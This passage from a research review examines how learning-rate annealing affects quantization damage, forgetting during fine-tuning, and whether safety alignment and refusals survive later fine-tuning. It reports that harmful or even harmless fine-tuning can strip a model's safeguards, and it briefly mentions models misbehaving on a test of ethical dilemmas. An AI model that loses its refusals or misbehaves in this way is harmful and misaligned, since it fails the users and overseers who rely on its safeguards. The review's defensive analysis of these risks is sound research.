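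The data mix also changed at those points, so these models have the same confound as the fine-tuning results for SmolLM3. The group removed it in their own runs by training a 160-million-parameter model on a single dataset for 100 billion tokens and annealing branches at several points from 12 billion tokens onward. Quantization damage spiked in every branch and ended at about the same level, however long the model had trained before annealing. The damage rose only slightly while the learning rate was constant.

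Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues came close to running the experiment needed to separate the effects of annealing and token count, though they studied quantization instead of fine-tuning. Their results point clearly to annealing. They argue that earlier studies blamed the amount of data because those studies used cosine schedules, in which a longer run also spends longer at low learning rates. When they repeated one of these studies, the damage from quantization grew with training length under cosine. Under WSD, it grew more slowly at 70 million parameters and not at all at 160 million. However, their longest run used about 600 tokens per parameter, while the overtraining experiments used up to several thousand, so token count could still matter at higher ratios.

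The largest Hessian eigenvalue and the Hessian trace both rose abruptly in the annealed branches. The trace followed nearly the same path as the quantization damage. Quantization changed the weights more in models trained with a higher peak learning rate, but it raised their loss less because the loss basin around them was flatter.

In the 60-million-parameter models with the longest pretraining, 4-bit quantization raised the loss only a third to a half as much with SAM as with AdamW. At 1 billion parameters, quantization lowered the AdamW model's average benchmark score from 43.2 to 38.9. The quantized SAM model scored 40.6, and its drop was 40% smaller. But about four fifths of that benefit comes from GSM8K, where the AdamW model fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM model from 42.5 to 35.2. Without GSM8K, SAM's drop is only about 17% smaller. Mathematics problems may be the most sensitive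 to small errors because they need many correct steps in a row, but a single benchmark is weak support for the 40% figure.

Damage from quantization can decrease with further training. In SmolLM3, it rose sharply during mid-training, then fell during SFT and again during preference training. A brittle base model may therefore become less brittle later, even if it loses some of its abilities.

### Whether merged models are flatter

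If the sharpness account is right, a merged model should be flatter than an annealed one. Averaging cancels much of the bouncing between the valley walls, but the model has never trained at a low learning rate, so it could not have drifted into a narrower part of the valley.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues report that averaging leads to wider minima than annealing in their 160-million-parameter model, and *Trajectory Soup* (2026) describes older work in which averaging often found flatter solutions. The averaged model had higher loss than the annealed branches at full precision, but it matched or beat all of them when the weights were quantized to 3 bits.

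Tian and colleagues found that annealing greatly worsened the condition number of the weight matrices, a measure of how strongly a matrix can amplify small changes in its input, and that this did not happen in merged models. They also found that annealing concentrated each matrix's effect in fewer directions, which they link to lower plasticity. Both results fit the idea that merged models are more robust, but they did not measure the curvature of the loss, and a model with well-conditioned weight matrices can still be in a region where the loss curves sharply.

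*Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes checkpoint averaging as a tradeoff between noise and lag. If a checkpoint of age $d=0,1,2,\dots$ has weight $w_d$ in the average, the lag is the average age, $\sum_d d\,w_d$, and the share of noise variance that remains is $\sum_d w_d^2$. An equal average of ten checkpoints has a lag of 4.5 and keeps 10% of the noise variance. Weights that fall linearly with age reduce the lag to 3 but keep 13%. In a 125-million-parameter model, linear weights did better at 4-bit quantization and equal weights did better at 2-bit, which disturbs the model more. The best way to merge therefore depends on what will happen to the model next.

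Merging also does little for a model that has already been annealed. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) averaged the last few checkpoints of the decay phase of a 0.5-billion-parameter model. This narrowed the loss gap from quantization by up to 10% with simple rounding and by up to 2% with GPTQ. Averaging made no noticeable difference when the quantized model was trained to imitate the original, and the final recipe omits it.

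The link between flatness and fine-tuning has not been established for merged models, because nobody has fine-tuned a merged and an annealed version of the same model at many learning rates and compared their frontiers. For now, the best evidence that merging reduces brittleness comes from quantization, and the SFT results of Tian and colleagues only weakly support the claim.

### Costs and benefits

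The table lists these remedies alongside the simpler ones of shortening or skipping the decay phase and fine-tuning more gently. The rows cover different models and use different measures, so they don't show which remedy is best.

| Remedy | Extra pretraining compute | Base model | After fine-tuning | Largest model fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter decay phase | None | Higher loss | Less forgetting | 60M |
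| No decay phase | None | Loss 0.05 to 0.13 higher | 0.3 to 1.1 points higher | 8B |
| SAM during decay or mid-training | 1% to 10% | 0.3 points lower at 1B | 22% to 35% less forgetting on three of four datasets | 1B |
| Merging instead of decay | None, but more storage | Loss 0.02 higher, benchmarks 1.3 points higher | 1.2 points higher | 16B |
| Smaller fine-tuning rate | None | Unchanged | Less forgetting, sometimes less learning | 14B |

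A developer who ships the base model unchanged has little reason to give up annealing. Merging may add about a point if the planned decay is short. Quantization changes the decision because people will then use the quantized model. In the OLMo 2 experiment, SAM lowered performance by 0.3 points at full precision and raised it by 1.7 points at 4 bits. If those figures hold, SAM gives a better average once more than about 15% of use is at 4 bits.

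A developer who also does the fine-tuning can test which option works best. A smaller fine-tuning learning rate is the natural first attempt because it takes almost no extra compute. Under WSD, the developer can then fine-tune an annealed model and a merged one from the same run. SAM takes more compute, especially over a decay phase as long as Nemotron 3 Super's, which was a fifth of training. Running SAM only over the last few tens of billions of tokens, as in the OLMo 2 experiment, would keep the extra compute small.

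Robustness matters most in a model that other people will adapt, because its developer can't choose their data or learning rates, and many of them will quantize the result. For such a model, SAM seems worth a small loss in base benchmarks, although the music result shows that the protection may not extend to every field. Also releasing a checkpoint from before the decay phase would help users who plan long further training. Flatter models may also need higher fine-tuning rates than users expect, as Marin's did, so it would help if the developer published rates that work.

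## What this means for alignment training

Alignment training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to be helpful and honest and to refuse harmful requests. Annealing could undermine it in two ways, because alignment training might erase abilities that an annealed model gained in pretraining, or later fine-tuning might erase the alignment. The experiments on learning rate schedules mostly concern the loss of abilities. Most of the evidence on the loss of alignment comes from experiments that varied the training data instead.

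### Abilities lost during alignment training

Several of the fine-tuning experiments used alignment data. Springer et al. and Rofin et al. fine-tuned models on Anthropic-HH, a set of dialogues in which people marked the better of two replies. Yano et al. and Watts et al. used Tülu 3, which includes two safety datasets, as Li, Tang et al. (2026) note in *Beyond Safe Data*. When annealed models do worse after such training, the result applies fairly directly to the first stage of alignment.

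But the scores measure ability more than alignment. Watts and colleagues measured what models kept from pretraining, and Yano and colleagues used AlpacaEval, which doesn't test whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring an aim of alignment, though its scores depend on knowledge as well as honesty. The constant-rate model beat the best annealed model on this test by 0.3 to 1.4 points, but that lead is too small, and the test is too narrow, to show that annealing makes a model less truthful.

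A refusal benchmark would be easy to add without new training, because the models that Yano and colleagues fine-tuned on Tülu 3 were already trained on its safety examples.

### Preference training and reinforcement learning

No one seems to have published a test that follows the effect of the pretraining schedule through preference training or reinforcement learning. Watts and colleagues list both as open questions. Yano and colleagues also stopped at SFT and left schedules that span several post-training stages to future work.

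One reason to expect a smaller effect in reinforcement learning is that its steps can be much smaller. In the OLMo 2 1B run, the learning rate in reinforcement learning was one sixtieth of the peak rate in SFT. If the steps were equally consistent in direction in both stages, the same number of steps would move the weights one sixtieth as far. The model would then forget about 1/3,600 as much, according to the quadratic forgetting formula. This is a rough inference, because reinforcement learning can run for many more steps and may move the weights in a direction where the loss rises more steeply.

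In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started reinforcement learning from annealed checkpoints. They first trained Llama 3 base models on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text, at a constant learning rate. They then trained three branches for another 20 billion tokens each, while the learning rate fell to a tenth of its earlier value. One branch included long worked solutions, one included short solutions, and one included a mix of both. Finally, they trained the 1B and 3B versions of each branch with reinforcement learning on math problems.

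This design doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate schedule. Wang and colleagues report no reinforcement learning run from the constant-rate checkpoint, which would have been the natural control. The data also changed when the learning rate began to fall, and the Llama models had already been annealed before the project began.

Wang and colleagues' results show that scores before reinforcement learning can be a poor guide to scores after it. At 3 billion parameters, the mixed branch averaged 27.3 on four math benchmarks and the long-solution branch averaged 23.5. After reinforcement learning, the long-solution branch was slightly ahead and matched Qwen2.5-3B, a model known for strong reasoning. Wang and colleagues also chose a gradual decay over a constant low rate for the branches based on scores before reinforcement learning. A comparison afterward might have favored the constant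 rate.

In a separate experiment, they started reinforcement learning from three points in a 100-billion-token run with a cosine schedule.

| Tokens seen | Approximate learning rate | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | $2.7\times10^{-5}$ | Clearly weakest | Weakest |
| 70 billion | $0.9\times10^{-5}$ | About equal to the last | Better |
| 100 billion | $0.3\times10^{-5}$ | About equal to the 70-billion checkpoint | Best |

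The last checkpoint had the lowest learning rate and the best results, so any harm annealing did here was smaller than the benefit of the extra text.

Research on choosing a checkpoint for reinforcement learning also seems to favor annealing, provided that every reduction in pretraining loss is equally useful. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used chess as a testbed and found that pretraining loss predicts performance after reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that checkpoints that solve more problems within a fixed number of attempts usually solve more after reinforcement learning too. Annealing lowers the loss, but the SFT results give reason to doubt that every reduction is equally useful, because the model with the highest pretraining loss had the best average score after SFT.

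### Whether alignment survives later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can erase alignment only after alignment training has produced it, so the relevant checkpoint is the aligned model. By then the learning rate has usually come down a second time. Yano and colleagues lowered it to zero during SFT, and Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) lowered it from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. Even a model pretrained at a constant rate has therefore usually gone through some annealing before a customer fine-tunes it.

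The second decay might even out the differences between pretraining schedules, but it may be too short. Minder and colleagues used 300,000 conversations in batches of 128, or about 2,300 steps. When Rofin and colleagues annealed SmolLM3 over 1,000 steps, its sharpness did not rise. A flat model could plausibly stay flat through SFT, but none of these groups measured sharpness before and after it.

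The forgetting formula can be adapted to this case. Let $A$ be the loss on a set of aligned replies, $\theta_A$ the aligned model's weights, $H_A$ the Hessian of $A$ at those weights and $\Delta$ the change from later fine-tuning. Then

$$A(\theta_A+\Delta)-A(\theta_A)\approx\nabla A(\theta_A)^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H_A\,\Delta$$

Watts and colleagues could drop the gradient term for pretraining text because training had gone on so long. Dropping it is less safe in alignment training. SFT often makes a single pass over the data, and later stages may train for other goals, so the gradient on aligned replies may be far from zero.

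If so, sharpness matters less. Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.01 in a direction where $A$ has slope 1 and curvature 10. The gradient term adds 0.01 to the loss and the curvature term only 0.0005. Tripling the curvature would raise the total increase in loss by about 10%. Sharpness would matter more for larger updates.

Average loss can also miss the failures that matter most. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. If the probability of the first token of a refusal fell from 90% to 40%, the loss on a 100-token reply would rise by only 0.008 per token, yet the model would often fail to refuse.

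Applying the sharpness account to alignment as well as abilities is therefore an inference. Yano and colleagues came closest to testing it when they found a higher Hessian trace in annealed models on Tülu 3 data, but they measured it before SFT. The evidence that a lower fine-tuning learning rate would help is somewhat better, since *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* found that a lower rate protected refusals among other abilities.

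A direct test would take fairly little compute because Minder and colleagues have released checkpoints from pretraining. A researcher could take one from just before the decay phase and its annealed counterpart, align both with the same data, and then fine-tune both on an unrelated subject at many learning rates. The researcher would then compare their refusal rates at equal loss on the new subject. Since SFT takes so few steps, the researcher could also add versions that keep the SFT learning rate constant to the end.

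### When to introduce safety data

Alignment learned only in post-training has proved fragile, so several groups have moved part of alignment training into pretraining. They varied the content or timing of the safety data, but none deliberately varied the learning rate.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. The safety data included example refusals and harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger. Some runs also had tags marking harmful text. They introduced the safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%, and trained a fourth model only on safe text. All four models then went through the same instruction and safety training, followed by one pass over GSM8K, a dataset of school math problems.

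With ordinary sampling, the model that started at 20% gave the fewest harmful answers after the math training. Sam and colleagues are less consistent about the other start times, favoring 20% to 60% in their abstract but 0% or 20% in their caption for this test. With a decoding method that drops continuations the model flags as harmful, starting at 0% worked best. They show the rates of harmful answers only in plots, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

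Starting earlier also means using more safety data, although the models trained on the most were not always the safest. In all three runs, the safety data continued to the end of pretraining, so the experiment can't show what happens when such data appears only early or only late.

Li and colleagues inserted a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after about every 100 words of pretraining text. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, decaying the learning rate over the last 20%, and used the same format in supervised fine-tuning. The model gave almost no harmful answers after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

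That result depended partly on precautions by the model's provider, who mixed about 30 of the original SFT examples into the new data and had the model begin each reply with a verdict. Without these precautions, the model complied with 20.75% of harmful requests. A model that learned the verdicts only in SFT also stayed robust after fine-tuning on GSM8K, so including them in pretraining wasn't necessary there, though it did help when the new data was itself harmful.

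The SFT learning rate in this experiment was $5\times10^{-4}$, the same as the pretraining peak. SFT therefore returned the learning rate to its peak, and may have undone much of the decay phase's effect on the model's sharpness.

Li and colleagues also built a synthetic world of drugs and their effects so they could control what a 135-million-parameter model learned. They used the same training settings in every run. After harmless fine-tuning, a model whose pretraining data left out the harmful statements still answered 43.2% of harmful requests. Adding safety verdicts to the same filtered data lowered this to 2.2%. The content of the data can evidently have a large effect on how often a model answers harmful requests, even when the learning rate schedule is fixed.

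Minder and colleagues added a short first-person comment to about a tenth of their pretraining documents. Another model wrote the comments to express the values in a constitution (a written set of principles). They compared models that saw these comments from the start of pretraining with models that saw them only in the decay phase. The larger models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. All the models received the same SFT.

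Early comments worked clearly better than late ones for values. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, the 3B model with comments from the start did 19 percentage points better at avoiding risky choices than the one with late comments. It led by 14 points on the harder questions about the constitution. For the 1.7B models, these leads were only about 4 and 7 points. Comments in the decay phase were enough for refusals, where the model with late comments matched or slightly beat the one with early comments.

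Minder and colleagues trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry education examples to see which effects of alignment training would survive. The table shows how often models complied with harmful requests before and after harmless fine-tuning. The two studies used different tests, so their rows are not directly comparable.

| Study | New training data | Before | After | After, with safety examples mixed in |
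|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues, all versions | Chemistry | About 2% | 20% to 60% | About 2% |
| Li and colleagues, with verdicts | GSM8K | Near zero | 20.75% | 0%, with replies also starting with a verdict |

Introducing the comments from the first token did not clearly protect refusals, but values held up better. Every model made worse choices after the chemistry training, though those with early comments still chose better than the others. The models could also no longer answer with a single letter, so Minder and colleagues had to supply the opening words of each answer to score them.

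Only 3,000 safety examples from the original SFT data, equal to 5% of the chemistry set's size, restored refusals. No experiment on learning rate schedules has shown nearly as large an effect on alignment. For a developer worried that fine-tuning on harmless data will weaken refusals, replaying some safety data is the obvious first step.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026), which Minder and colleagues cite as related work, compared kinds of alignment training data on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated its own misbehavior on a test that used fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution also helped. Training on cases resembling the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. These findings concern how far alignment extends to new situations, not whether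 it survives later training.

### Safety data in the decay phase

Where safety data sits in pretraining also determines the learning rate it meets. When the rate falls linearly to zero, steps in the decay phase are on average half as large as at the peak, and the last examples barely move the weights. But small steps also protect recent learning from whatever comes next. In the simple valley with curvature $\gamma$, the effect that an update at step $t$ still has at the end of training, step $T$, is proportional to

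$$\eta_t\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}(1-\eta_s\gamma)$$

In a nearly flat direction, later steps erase almost none of an example's effect. Its influence therefore depends only on the learning rate when the model saw it, and data in the decay phase counts about half as much on average as earlier data. In a steep direction, later steps overwrite earlier ones. If the decay phase lasts 25,000 steps (about what Minder and colleagues planned for the 3B models) and each step at the peak rate removes 0.1% of the effect of earlier steps, almost nothing from the constant phase survives. Examples about four fifths of the way through the decay phase then have the most influence.

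This would fit Minder and colleagues' results if refusals depended on steep directions and values on flat ones, but nobody has checked. They themselves suggest that recent exposure to the comments strengthens the refusals learned in SFT, and that the decay phase may also have some effect.

Smaller steps don't necessarily mean weaker training. In the decay-phase version, the steps were smaller but the loss covered only the comments, whereas in the early version the comments made up about half a percent of the training tokens.

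The late version also had a much longer decay phase, about 73,000 steps instead of 25,000, because each commented document took up a whole training sequence. This difference is unlikely to explain the late version's weaker values, although a longer decay phase could in principle make a model more fragile. A third version, which saw the comments both early and late, had the same long decay phase and did about as well on values as the version with early comments alone.

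### Adaptability and safeguards

Yano and colleagues recommend releasing models pretrained without a decay phase because others can adapt them more easily. Kotha and Liang also ask developers to release the optimizer's state from before the decay phase. But a model that is easier to adapt may also be easier to adapt for harm. Yano and colleagues address safety only in general terms, encouraging "appropriate safety measures during post-training".

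For base models, the extra risk seems modest. A checkpoint from before the decay phase has usually had no alignment training, so it has no safeguards to remove. The same is true of the annealed base models that many developers already publish. Skipping the decay phase also brought only small gains after SFT. The benefit could be larger for someone with very little data, because the data savings that Kotha and Liang found with an unbroken schedule don't depend on the data being harmless.

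If flatness protects alignment as well as abilities, it would help a hospital or software company that fine-tunes an aligned model on harmless data and doesn't want to lose its refusals. It would do much less against people who want to remove the refusals, because they choose the data and can keep training. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned their model on harmful examples without the provider's precautions, it complied with 79.5% of harmful requests.

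Making a model hard to adapt would be a poor defense against harmful fine-tuning. Anyone can adapt a rigid model by raising the learning rate, so rigidity would mainly hinder honest users who follow the usual recipe. A brittle model is worse, because ordinary fine-tuning could accidentally remove its safeguards.

Making a model too resistant to change before alignment training could also be a mistake, because pretraining can teach bad habits as well as useful abilities, and a resistant model may keep both. The larger feature drift that Rofin and colleagues saw in annealed checkpoints might even help those models learn new behavior, but it is unknown whether that behavior would include better values.

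A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can set the learning rate and mix in safety examples. A company that publishes its weights can't, but it could release a few thousand safety examples with the model and recommend a learning rate for fine-tuning. This wouldn't prevent deliberate misuse, but it would help the many users who don't want to remove the safeguards and may not know that fine-tuning on a chemistry course can remove them.
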